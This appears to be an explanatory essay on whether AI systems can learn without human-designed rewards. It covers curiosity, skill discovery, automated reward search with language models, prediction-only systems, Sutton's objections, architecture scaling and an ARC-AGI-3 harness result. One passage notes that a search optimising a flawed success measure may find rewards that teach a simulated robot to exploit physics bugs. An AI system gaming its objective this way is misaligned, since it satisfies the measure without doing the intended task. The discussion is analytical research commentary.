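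Burda and colleagues suspect that the agent's success is partly due to how the games were designed. A well-made game keeps showing players new things as they progress, so an agent that seeks novelty tends to progress too. In Breakout, each broken brick makes the pattern of bricks more complicated, so an agent looking for new patterns scores points as a by-product. The experiment therefore removed human knowledge from the reward but left much of it in the environment. A curious agent might learn far less that is useful in an environment that nobody had designed to be interesting.

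Curiosity also has a well-known weakness, called the noisy television problem. Suppose the reward is the squared prediction error, and a door always opens when the agent pushes it. Opening counts as 1, and the network at first predicts 0. If the error halves with each push, the rewards are 1, 0.25, 0.06 and so on. If a television shows 0 or 1 at random, the best possible prediction is 0.5, so the reward is 0.25 every time. From the third push onwards, the television is more rewarding than the door, and a better prediction network would not help.

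Burda and colleagues tested agents in a maze with nine rooms and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the farthest room. An agent with only this reward never found the goal, while an agent that was also curious usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and an action that changed it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

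Other researchers had already proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead of error as a remedy. In the example, the television would stop being rewarding once the network had settled on 0.5. But a person still has to choose this formula, and it can reward an agent for getting steadily better at predicting something irrelevant to any task.

### Learning distinct skills

A curious agent learns a single policy. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, wanted an agent to acquire a whole repertoire before anyone gives it a task. At the start of each episode, their program draws a number z at random and passes it to the policy as an extra input. The behaviour that goes with one value of z is called a skill. A second network, the discriminator, tries to infer z from the state s that the agent has reached, and the agent's reward is

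log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p is the probability of drawing it. With ten equally likely skills, p is 0.1. If the discriminator is 90% sure of the right skill, the reward is log 9, or about 2.2. If it can only guess, the reward is 0. A skill therefore earns reward by taking the agent to states where the other skills rarely go.

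The full objective comes from information theory. It is

H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z],

where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first two terms together are the mutual information between skills and states, which is how much uncertainty about the skill disappears when an observer sees the state. With ten skills it can be at most log 10, or about 2.3. The last term rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can within each skill. A skill that has to stay recognisable in spite of random actions must keep well away from the others, which spreads the skills out.

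A simulated two-legged robot, the half cheetah, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to do flips and to fall over. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. These results are remarkable because the reward has no term for walking. But the objective also rewards falling over as much as running if an observer can tell them apart. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in a small grid world, if the term for random actions is ignored, an ideal pair of skills divides the grid in half, with one skill moving around the top and the other around the bottom.

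*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem: by default, the method discourages two skills from visiting the same state. Useful skills often overlap, as cooking and washing up both use the sink. Eysenbach and colleagues show that skills can still share states if those states lead to distinctive ones. Their agents learned to leave a shared hallway because they could separate in the room beyond it.

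The skills became useful once a reward or a demonstration specified a task. Eysenbach and colleagues picked the skill that scored best on a task and trained it further on that task's reward. This was faster than starting from scratch, although their comparison leaves out the time spent learning the skills. They also trained a controller that chose a skill for the ant every 100 steps. The ant had to visit five points in order, with a reward only on reaching each one, and the controller did much better than standard RL methods that chose every movement separately. It did better still when the researchers gave the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass, because this gave the agent the information that position was what mattered. Given demonstrations, the half cheetah imitated three of four behaviours, failing only at the handstand.

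Skill learning is thus a kind of pretraining. *UpSkill* (2026) later applied the same idea to language models, using mutual information to make their responses more diverse. People wrote the formulas for both curiosity and skill learning, so these methods remove only the need to design a reward for each task during pretraining.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked a program to find the reward. They first fixed a measure of success, which they called fitness. The program then tried thousands of rewards, let an agent learn from each one, and kept the reward whose agents had the highest average fitness. In symbols, the search looks for

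r* = argmax J(L(r)),

where r is a candidate reward, L(r) is the behaviour that results when the learner trains on r, and J is the measure of success. This is a two-level problem. At the inner level, an agent changes its behaviour to get more reward, and at the outer level, a search changes the reward to get more success.

Singh and colleagues found that using the measure of success as the reward, so that r = J, can work badly. In one experiment, an agent lives in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking does not raise fitness directly, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, so it has to keep going back to the water.

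Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards based on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The best one gave −0.05 to an agent that was both hungry and thirsty, but −0.01 to one that was only hungry. A hungry agent therefore gained 0.04 by quenching its thirst, even if it didn't eat. Every reward that beat the best food-only reward also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because if it was too large, the agent drank enough but did not eat enough.

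In another experiment the agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one version there was no food during the first half of its life, so it could learn nothing from fitness in that period. The best reward still encouraged the agents to open boxes, so they practised and could eat as soon as the food appeared. An observer might have called this play. The search selected this reward because, across many lifetimes, agents that had played with boxes ate more later.

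The difference between r* and J probably comes from the learner's limitations. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with an agent that hunts for worms in three corridors and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. When it planned eight or more steps ahead, it could always see a route to the next worm, and rewarding it only for eating was optimal. When it planned only a few steps ahead, it did better with an additional reward for actions it had not tried recently, because this made it explore systematically. In some cases the better reward helped as much as planning two steps further ahead.

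The effect was much larger when the agent could not see a worm until it was standing on it. When rewarded only for eating, the agent ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate one every 167. With the best reward the search found, it ate one every 13 steps. An agent that could keep track of where the worm might be ate one every 9 steps without any special reward.

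A reward found by search therefore partly compensates for a particular learner's limits, and Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited learner would gain nothing from it. This makes it risky to infer the goal from the reward. *The pursuit of happiness* uses "objective reward" for the designer's task and "subjective reward" for the signal that the agent learns from.

Singh and colleagues could try every reward on their list because their worlds were tiny. Barto (2010) describes a faster method for the same food and box tasks. It starts from a random reward and adjusts it in the direction that raises fitness. Both methods need a person to decide beforehand what the reward may depend on. A robot's reward could depend on any combination of dozens of joint angles, speeds and distances, so searching for a good one requires some idea of what a sensible reward looks like.

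### Language models that write reward code

Language models can propose plausible rewards because they were trained on a great deal of code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed, and writes 16 candidate rewards as Python programs. A standard RL algorithm trains a policy on each candidate, and Eureka selects the best one using the benchmark's success score. GPT-4 then receives the best program, with a record of how the score and each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Each search runs for five rounds, and Eureka repeats the search five times, for a total of 400 candidates per task.

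The tests covered 29 tasks, from simple balancing to passing objects between two hands. The RL researchers who designed the tasks had written the rewards used for comparison. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks. This figure appears to include ties, since their detailed results show that Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine tasks from one benchmark and on 15 of the 20 from another.

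The comparison is not quite even. Eureka had an advantage because it selected its rewards using the same score that was used to compare them with the human rewards, and it could discard hundreds of failures. But the human rewards also had an advantage, because the RL algorithm ran with settings that suited them. Ma and colleagues also cite a survey in which 92% of RL researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Eureka automates this trial and error and can try more rewards than a person would, so it is not very surprising that it does better.

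*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the search more reliable. They point out that Eureka builds each round only on the best reward from the previous round, so one bad round can set it back. R2E keeps the five best rewards so far and prompts the language model in three roles: to propose unusual rewards, to make cautious corrections, and to combine two good rewards into a new one. The table uses their measurements of both methods on six tasks, with the same language model. A score of 0 means no better than rewarding success alone, and 1 means as good as the human-written reward.

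| Simulated task | Eureka | R2E |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Anymal (a four-legged robot) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Quadcopter | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Allegro hand | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Franka arm opening a cabinet | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| Shadow hand | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The cabinet task, where the human reward worked badly, raises the averages a lot. Without it, they would be 1.1 for Eureka and 1.4 for R2E. Eureka also fell below the human reward on the Shadow hand, although in 2023 it had at least matched human rewards on every task from this benchmark. Its Shadow hand results varied widely between runs, and the newer test used a different language model, so the advantage over human experts is real but less dependable than it appears from the averages.

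In both methods the language model sees the results of earlier trials, but its own weights never change. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, train the model that proposes the rewards as well. It combines four checks into a formula such as

g₁ + g₂g₃/2 − g₄/3,

where g₁ is 1 if the agent completed the task, and the others rate the early, middle and late steps of the attempt. An agent that succeeds and has ratings of 0.5, 1 and 0 would get 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25. Each formula trains a separate agent, and that agent's success rate on tasks kept out of its training serves as the reward for the proposer.

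Cheng and colleagues tested the method in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. On kinds of task absent from training, agents succeeded 65% of the time with a reward found this way, compared with 56% for the strongest method with a hand-designed reward and 30% for a reward based on success alone. A version that chose a new formula for each stage of training reached 76%. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. Agents trained only on the MATH problem set solved 59.1% of its test problems when the reward was correctness alone, and 60.5% with the discovered formula. Averaging the four mathematics checks instead gave 54.9%, so the search was useful partly because it could learn to ignore some of the checks people had supplied.

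In *READY*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) apply the idea outside robotics, to systems that learn to steer optimisation programs. Their search starts from the human-written reward and adds a new reward to the initial population only if it scores better. This largely guarantees an improvement over the human reward, at least on the problems used for scoring. More interestingly, they report that some of the rewards also helped optimisation systems other than the ones they were designed for.

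### Searching for the learning rule

A search can also alter how an agent learns. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn from an expert's demonstrations. A discriminator estimates ρ, which is how often the expert takes an action in a given situation divided by how often the agent does. A formula then turns ρ into a reward, and researchers have proposed several, including log ρ and log(1 + ρ). If the expert takes an action half as often as the agent does, log ρ gives −0.69, which discourages the action, while log(1 + ρ) gives 0.41, which slightly encourages it.

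Chirra and colleagues gave four such formulas to a language model, which combined and modified them. The researchers kept the new formulas whose agents behaved most like the expert. The final formula beat the human-designed ones in environments not used in the search, and it also worked with a different RL algorithm. People still set the standard of success by supplying ten demonstrations for each task. The demonstrations came from agents trained by RL, so a conventional reward had probably already shaped what counted as expert behaviour.

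*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) takes this further by learning the update rule itself. In REINFORCE, people decided how each reward should change the policy. When the rule is learned, a search makes such decisions, and it can compare rules by how much reward their agents collect. This removes human design from the learning algorithm but not from the reward, since the agents still learn from the rewards they are given. Eureka does the opposite, changing the reward and leaving the learning algorithm alone.

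### Has the human gone, or moved up a level?

All of these searches need an outer measure of success, J. Suppose an engineer left J out and scored each candidate reward by how much of it the agent collected. The search would choose a reward that is always as high as possible, whatever the agent does, and the agent would learn nothing from it. So the measure of success must be independent of the reward the search is choosing. Another search could choose J, but that search would need its own measure of success, and so on. Nobody had to choose evolution's criterion, but in the experiments above, the researchers ended this regress by choosing J themselves.

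One could conclude that these experiments only shift the human's work from designing the reward to designing J. The researchers also supplied more than J. Singh and colleagues decided that the reward could depend on hunger and thirst, which was most of the insight the agent needed. Cheng and colleagues wrote the checks that their proposer combines. GPT-4 learned to write rewards from text and code written by people. Ma and colleagues argue that its training data probably contained little about these particular benchmarks, but GPT-4 didn't have to invent the idea of rewarding a hand for approaching an object.

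A mistake in J also carries over to the reward. If J measures how far a simulated robot travels, a search may well find a reward that teaches the robot to exploit an error in the simulator's physics. A more extensive search could make this worse because it tries more ways of raising the same flawed number. Chang and colleagues' method never shows J to the agent, but this doesn't prevent the problem because the search still selects whatever raises J.

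A person who supplies only J has a smaller job than one who writes the whole reward, because recognising success takes much less knowledge than guiding a learner towards it. In Singh and colleagues' search, nobody specified that an agent should value water, or that playing with empty boxes would be useful later. Ma and colleagues used Eureka to teach a simulated hand to spin a pen rapidly, a task on which they say manual reward design had failed. They arranged the training in stages, but nobody had to work out which finger movements to reward.

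The searches have replaced much of the human knowledge used to guide learning, but people still decide what counts as success. Some researchers would not want to hand over that decision. Ma and colleagues see an advantage in letting people watch a robot trained with Eureka, describe in words what they dislike, and get a revised reward.

For narrow systems, these experiments give fairly clear answers to two readings of the question of whether systems can learn without a human-designed reward. If the environment supplies the reward, narrow systems can learn from very simple signals, such as reaching the end of a maze, and curiosity can help when those signals are rare. Under a strict definition, however, these rewards are still human-designed. If the machine must find the reward, narrow systems can still learn, provided that a person may choose the measure of success. Machine-found rewards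 often train better agents than expert-written ones, at least in simulators, where it is practical to train hundreds of agents and discard most of them.

Doing the same for a general system would be harder. Whether a cabinet opens is a reasonable measure of success at opening it. To measure general ability, someone would have to decide which goals to test and how much each one matters. Every candidate reward would also require training a new system broad enough to be tested on those goals.

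## What systems trained only to predict can do

The remaining reading of the second question is whether a system can learn with no reward of any kind. Many systems already do this by learning to reproduce data. They are also possible counterexamples to the claim that reward is necessary for general AI.

### Protein structures

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and similar sequences in other organisms. Its main training objective measured how far the predicted atoms were from the positions biologists had found by experiment. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports results from a blind test on unpublished structures. The median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the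 next best method.

A narrow system can therefore learn without any reward, as image classifiers had shown years earlier. AlphaFold 2 is also relevant to the objection from Silver and colleagues that imitation may not go beyond what people already do. It went well beyond what people could do because its examples came from nature instead of human behaviour. It still needed a great deal from people, including well over 100,000 measured structures and a network designed around the geometry of proteins.

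### GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), was trained on a much broader range of subjects, since people write about almost everything. It has 175 billion adjustable weights and learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of text. To give it a task, a user writes a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and GPT-3 continues the text. Its weights do not change, so it keeps nothing from the examples after the text ends.

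GPT-3 correctly answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test when its prompt included examples, and 64% when it had only an instruction. It added two-digit numbers perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 80% with three digits and 9% with five. It did no better than guessing at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

These results were uneven, but later models improved on them without reward. Minerva, a 2022 Google model, was trained only to predict text, much of it mathematical. It correctly answered about half of the competition problems in the MATH dataset when it used its most common answer from many attempts. By then developers had begun to add reward after pretraining, so most of the strongest later models don't clearly show what prediction alone can do.

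GPT-3 is good evidence that training only to predict can produce broad abilities, even though it did many of its tasks badly. It is weaker evidence against the claim that general AI requires reward, because defenders of that claim can say GPT-3 was too unreliable to count as general, especially on tasks that take many steps.

### Gato and borrowed skill

A system trained only to predict can also act if its training data include actions. *A Generalist Agent*, a 2022 paper from DeepMind, describes Gato, a network with about 1.2 billion weights. The developers turned text, images, button presses and joint movements into one kind of token sequence, and the network learned to predict the next token. When that token is an action, predicting it amounts to imitating a demonstration.

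Gato trained on demonstrations of 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and a real robot arm that stacks blocks. It reached at least half of the demonstrator's score on more than 450 of them. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), it did worse than specialist RL agents and needed further training for tasks it had not seen. Its successor *RoboCat* (2023) followed the same procedure and needed 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each new real-world task. It then generated more data for the next round of training.

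Many of Gato's demonstrations came from agents that had learned each task from its reward. Gato never received those rewards, but it copied behaviour that those agents had found by trial and error. It therefore shows that one network can learn many skills without training on reward, but not that those skills could have been discovered without reward. The method also depends on having an expert to copy for each task.

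The useful question is whether a system itself has to receive a reward. Reward may also have shaped GPT-3's training text, since people wrote it and people learn partly from pleasure and pain. But if that makes GPT-3 reward-trained, then AlphaFold 2 is too, because proteins are products of natural selection, which Silver and colleagues treat as a kind of reward. No system that learns from the living world could then count against the claim that reward is necessary.

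### How much information a reward carries

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, gave a well-known argument for prediction in a 2016 lecture. If intelligence is a cake, he said, unsupervised learning (learning from data without labels) is the cake itself, supervised learning is the icing and RL is the cherry. He based this on how much information each kind of training signal provides. He estimated that RL provides a few bits for some examples, supervised learning provides 10 to 10,000 bits per example, and predicting video provides millions.

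A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The result of a game that ends in a win or a loss is therefore worth at most one bit. If the player wins 99% of the time, the average result is worth only

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated from people's guesses at the next letter that English contains roughly one bit of information per character, or about 3,000 bits on a page of 3,000 characters. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games of self-play produced at most 4.9 million bits of results, one for each win or loss, which equals about 1,600 pages of text. GPT-3's training text, at about four characters per token, contained roughly 250,000 times as much information as those results.

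These figures quantify Turing's old worry about teaching by reward and punishment. The number of bits in a signal is only an upper limit on how much it can teach. A page of random letters contains more than 10,000 bits and teaches nothing, and many of the bits in a page of real text reflect which of two equally good words the writer chose. A win or a loss carries little information, but that information bears directly on what the player needs to know.

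The count also leaves out what a program can work out for itself. Reading 1,600 pages about Go is unlikely to make a beginner the best player in the world, but AlphaGo Zero's search used the rules of the game to produce training targets for every move.

Silver and colleagues reply that learned predictions of reward act as extra signals. This applies here too, since a game of 200 moves can produce 200 prediction errors instead of one result. They add that an agent can plan with a learned model of its observations, or learn by watching other agents.

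Value estimates pass information about winning back to the positions where it is useful, but all of that information comes from the results of games. A learned model adds information, because every observation is a new fact about the environment, but the agent acquires that model by prediction. This part of the reply therefore supports much of LeCun's position, since most of what the agent knows could come from predicting its observations, even if reward determines what the agent does with that knowledge. LeCun also includes reinforcement learning, as the cherry on his cake, so the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest.

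### What shapes an agent's picture of the world

Dreamer, an RL agent from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, makes it possible to test part of this. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe its third version, DreamerV3, which has three parts that learn at the same time:

- The world model compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It must also be able to reconstruct the image from the code.
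- The critic estimates the return from each situation.
- The actor learns to choose actions that lead to a high return. It practises on sequences of up to 16 steps that the world model has imagined, not on the game itself.

DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. In the video game Minecraft, it learned to find diamonds without human demonstrations. It received a reward of 1 for each of twelve milestones, from a log to a diamond. Every trained agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but at the end of training the agents found one in only 0.4% of episodes.

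Two kinds of error can shape how Dreamer summarises each image. Errors in predicting reward and value can push it to keep whatever matters for the task, while errors in reconstructing the image push it to keep whatever is visible. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) blocked one of these learning signals at a time on 14 tasks. Dreamer's performance suffered much more without the reconstruction signal than without the reward and value signals. The reward and value signals gave an additional improvement on some of the tasks.

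Results for the previous version were more mixed. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that preventing the reward signal from shaping the code improved performance on 15 games, reduced it on 22 and made no difference on 18. The paper suggests that a code not tied to rewards the agent has already met may generalise better to new situations. That could explain the 15 improvements, but the reward signal seems to have helped slightly more often than it hurt.

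The experiment supports the view that an agent learns to represent its world mostly by prediction and learns what to do in it from reward. Blocking the reward signal from the code did not remove reward from the agent. The actor still learned from predicted rewards in both conditions, and without them it would have had no reason to prefer a diamond to a patch of grass. Reward also affected which images the agent saw, because an agent that learns to dig for iron sees caves that a random agent would rarely reach.

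Reconstructing images is inefficient because the network also has to model details that no one could predict or use. Hafner and colleagues also point out that if an agent's representations depend mostly on prediction, it could learn them in advance from data without rewards, such as internet videos.

### Planning towards a picture

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach that uses no reward in either stage. LeCun co-wrote the paper, and the system follows part of his proposed modular design for intelligent machines. In the first stage, the developers hid parts of clips from more than a million hours of internet video and trained a network to predict a learned summary of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. This let the network represent the path of a moving object while ignoring the exact position of every blade of grass.

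Training on video alone does not teach a network what its own actions would do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the video-trained network and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The second network learned to predict the next summary from the current summary and the arm's position and next movement. The recordings included failures as well as successes, and the network received no information about which were which or what the operator was trying to do.

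To use the system, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The program then looks for the actions a that minimise

E(a) = ‖P(a) − z‖,

where P(a) is the predicted summary after those actions, z is the summary of the goal picture, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. In one test it tried 800 random actions, moved its guesses towards the best of them, and repeated this ten times, which took 16 seconds. The robot then made the chosen movement, took a new picture and planned again.

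Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a network that had learned to imitate robot demonstrations and was given the same kind of goal pictures. The table gives the share of successful attempts.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
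| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

Each figure is based on only 20 attempts, so small differences between tasks mean little. But the advantage over Octo is large on most tasks, even though Octo was trained on far more robot data. Predicting the effects of actions seems to have been more useful here than copying an expert's actions.

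The researchers gave the system considerable help. They tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. For the tasks in the last two rows, they also supplied two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the robot's grip and one with the object near its destination.

A simplified example shows why the intermediate pictures matter. Suppose the distance to the goal is the hand's distance from its target position plus the cup's distance from its own. The cup starts 10 cm to the left of the hand, and the goal is for the hand to hold it 30 cm to the right of the hand's starting position. The total distance is then 30 + 40 = 70 cm. Moving the hand 10 cm towards the cup raises it to 80 cm, while moving 10 cm away lowers it to 60 cm. A planner that looks only one movement ahead will therefore leave the cup behind. If the goal is instead a picture of the hand holding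 the cup at the cup's starting position, moving the hand 10 cm left reduces the distance from 10 cm to 0.

*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as planning without any task-specific training or reward. One could object that the distance to the goal is itself a kind of reward. The program would choose the same actions if it received a reward equal to minus the distance, and the intermediate pictures guide the robot much as the small rewards for each step towards the exit of a maze do.

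But nothing learns from this distance, so it is not a reward in the sense of a number the learner receives. The networks' weights stay the same while the robot works, and the program calculates the distance for movements it has only simulated. The claim of reward-free training is therefore correct. But the goal came from people rather than from prediction, because people chose the picture and wrote the rule that the program should try to match it.

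V-JEPA 2 uses what it learned from prediction to plan toward a goal the user gives it. This may be an advantage for general AI, because the user can change the goal by supplying a new picture, without retraining the system. V-JEPA 2 is still far from general AI, because the robot can only move and grip things on a table, and the system's predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

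### Sutton's objection to next-word prediction

Language models also get their goals from prompts at the time of use. Sutton thinks this is not enough. He gave several objections in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and they need separate answers.

Sutton's most basic objection is that a next-word predictor has no goal. He follows McCarthy in defining intelligence by the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggests that predicting the next token is the model's goal, Sutton answers that it doesn't count, because predicting tokens has no influence on which tokens arrive. This seems right about training, where the model is like a weather forecaster who aims only to be accurate, not to change the weather.

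A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a LessWrong forum post, replies that the goals need not be the system's own, since one can easily imagine an intelligent servant. This is a good reply if general AI means a system that can reach many different goals, because under that definition the goals can come from anywhere. But the reply doesn't settle whether a system that has only learned to predict text can pursue a user's goal competently over many steps, which GPT-3 mostly could not do.

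Sutton also objects that a language model gets no feedback from the world. An RL agent can check whether an action brought reward, and an agent with a world model can check whether its prediction came true. He says a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen, and no fact determines what it should have said. He adds that unexpected events don't surprise it in any meaningful sense, because it doesn't change in response to them.

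Patel replies that a model can predict a user's response if asked, and can notice a mistake partway through a math problem and start again. Sutton accepts that the model would answer the question, but says a real prediction would lead it to learn from its error.

During pretraining, a language model learns from its errors in predicting the next token. Sutton says the next token is only what the model should say. But much of the training text records events, such as a customer's answer to a salesperson or the error message that followed a line of code. To predict these, the model has to learn something about consequences, though only about those that somebody wrote down.

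Sutton is right that the model doesn't learn permanently from what happens after training, because its weights normally stay fixed. This is a serious limitation for a system that is supposed to work in one place for months, but it results from how developers use the models, not from next-word prediction. AlphaZero learned entirely from reward, and its weights also stay fixed during a match.

Sutton's own example of a world model also shows that feedback from the world doesn't have to be a reward. V-JEPA 2's second network predicted the result of each arm movement, and the next picture showed whether the prediction was right. A system that lacks feedback can therefore get it by acting and observing the results, though the lack of a goal is still a reason to add something like reward.

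The disagreement with the most practical consequences is about whether learning can start from imitation. Patel suggests that imitation gives a model a reasonable first idea of how to approach problems, so that it gets some answers right and can then learn from experience. Sutton rejects this, arguing that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at some truth, and that without a goal there is no truth about what to say.

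His argument does not seem to work, because knowledge can become useful for a later goal, as it did for Tolman's rats when food appeared in their maze. Starting from imitation also makes early successes more common. If pretraining raises a model's success rate from one in a million tries to one in ten, the model will at first learn 100,000 times faster when trained on plain expected reward.

Sutton also argues from the history of AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he observed that methods built on human knowledge tend to lose eventually to methods that rely on computation. He now expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models in the same way. He tells Patel that starting with human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but that in practice it always has been, perhaps because researchers become attached to it.

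AlphaGo Zero is probably the best example in his favour, because it learned Go from scratch and beat programs that had started from human games. But learning from scratch was practical in Go because the program had a fast simulator with an exact score. An agent that had to discover language, medicine and engineering through its own trials would have no such simulator, and it would learn very little from most of its early attempts.

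## Architecture as the source of capability

Systems trained on the same data with the same objective can end up with very different abilities, as AlphaGo Zero's developers found when they compared networks with different architectures trained on the same games. Those who credit architecture with producing general AI claim that when the data and objective are fixed, a system's structure determines what it can learn. This could mean that some structures can never learn certain things, or only that they need far more computation to learn them, which is what most experiments measure.

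### Transformers and recurrent networks

Most large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer uses attention, which connects each token directly to every earlier token in the context. The leading language models before it were recurrent networks, such as the LSTM. A recurrent network processes one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each one.

This difference limits what a recurrent network can do. If its memory holds 1,000 bits, it can't reliably repeat a list of 2,000 random bits, however long it trains. Ordinary text rarely requires such exact recall, so only experiments could show how much the limit matters in practice.

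In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text with the same context length. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but they fell behind on later tokens, where there was more to remember. The transformer's proportions mattered much less. A transformer with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers.

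Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the gap between the two designs depends on scale. They fitted their results with the formula

L − 1.9 = A / C^α,

where L is the prediction loss, C is the computation used in training, and A is a constant for each design. The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no network can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much computation therefore removes about 19% of the avoidable loss for a transformer, but only 14% for an LSTM.

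The effect of this modest difference grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reduce the avoidable loss to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. With these exponents, the gap grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the transformer's computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gap was about 77 times at 2017 training budgets and, even for an early transformer recipe, 352 times at 2023 budgets.

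The larger figures are extrapolations from networks with fewer than 30 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations they considered made training 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, that estimate could fall to 485 or rise to 35,860. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. But the growth of the gap seems to come from the basic design, since undoing four later improvements to the transformer only lowered α from 0.093 to 0.089.

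A recurrent design can also do well at scale. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern recurrent network, in 672 training runs. The networks had between 80 million and 7 billion weights and used the same data and training recipe. For any given amount of training compute, xLSTM reached a lower loss. Beck and colleagues suggest that this is because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. xLSTM's compute grows only in proportion to the length, so the same amount of compute can train a larger xLSTM. When each design used its compute optimally, models of the same size had nearly the same loss.

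This comparison may favour xLSTM somewhat, because xLSTM's developers ran the comparison, adapted the training recipe from one of their own models, and used a transformer design from 2023. The result still casts doubt on whether attention is indispensable. Architecture can determine whether a system is affordable, but different architectures can give similar results. These experiments cannot show whether architecture matters more than reward, because every network in them learned only to predict text.

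### The software around a fixed model

Broadly defined, a system's architecture includes the software around the network. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a September 2026 test in which this software made a very large difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

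A program called a harness shows the model each state of the game and passes on its moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the context management OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. The table gives Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort.

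| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers an explanation, based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

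Astra's weights were the same with both harnesses, so the harness must account for the difference in scores. A test that gives a model a poor memory can therefore greatly underestimate its abilities. Replacing the model also made a very large difference, since Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7% with the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which combines the effects of the model and the harness.

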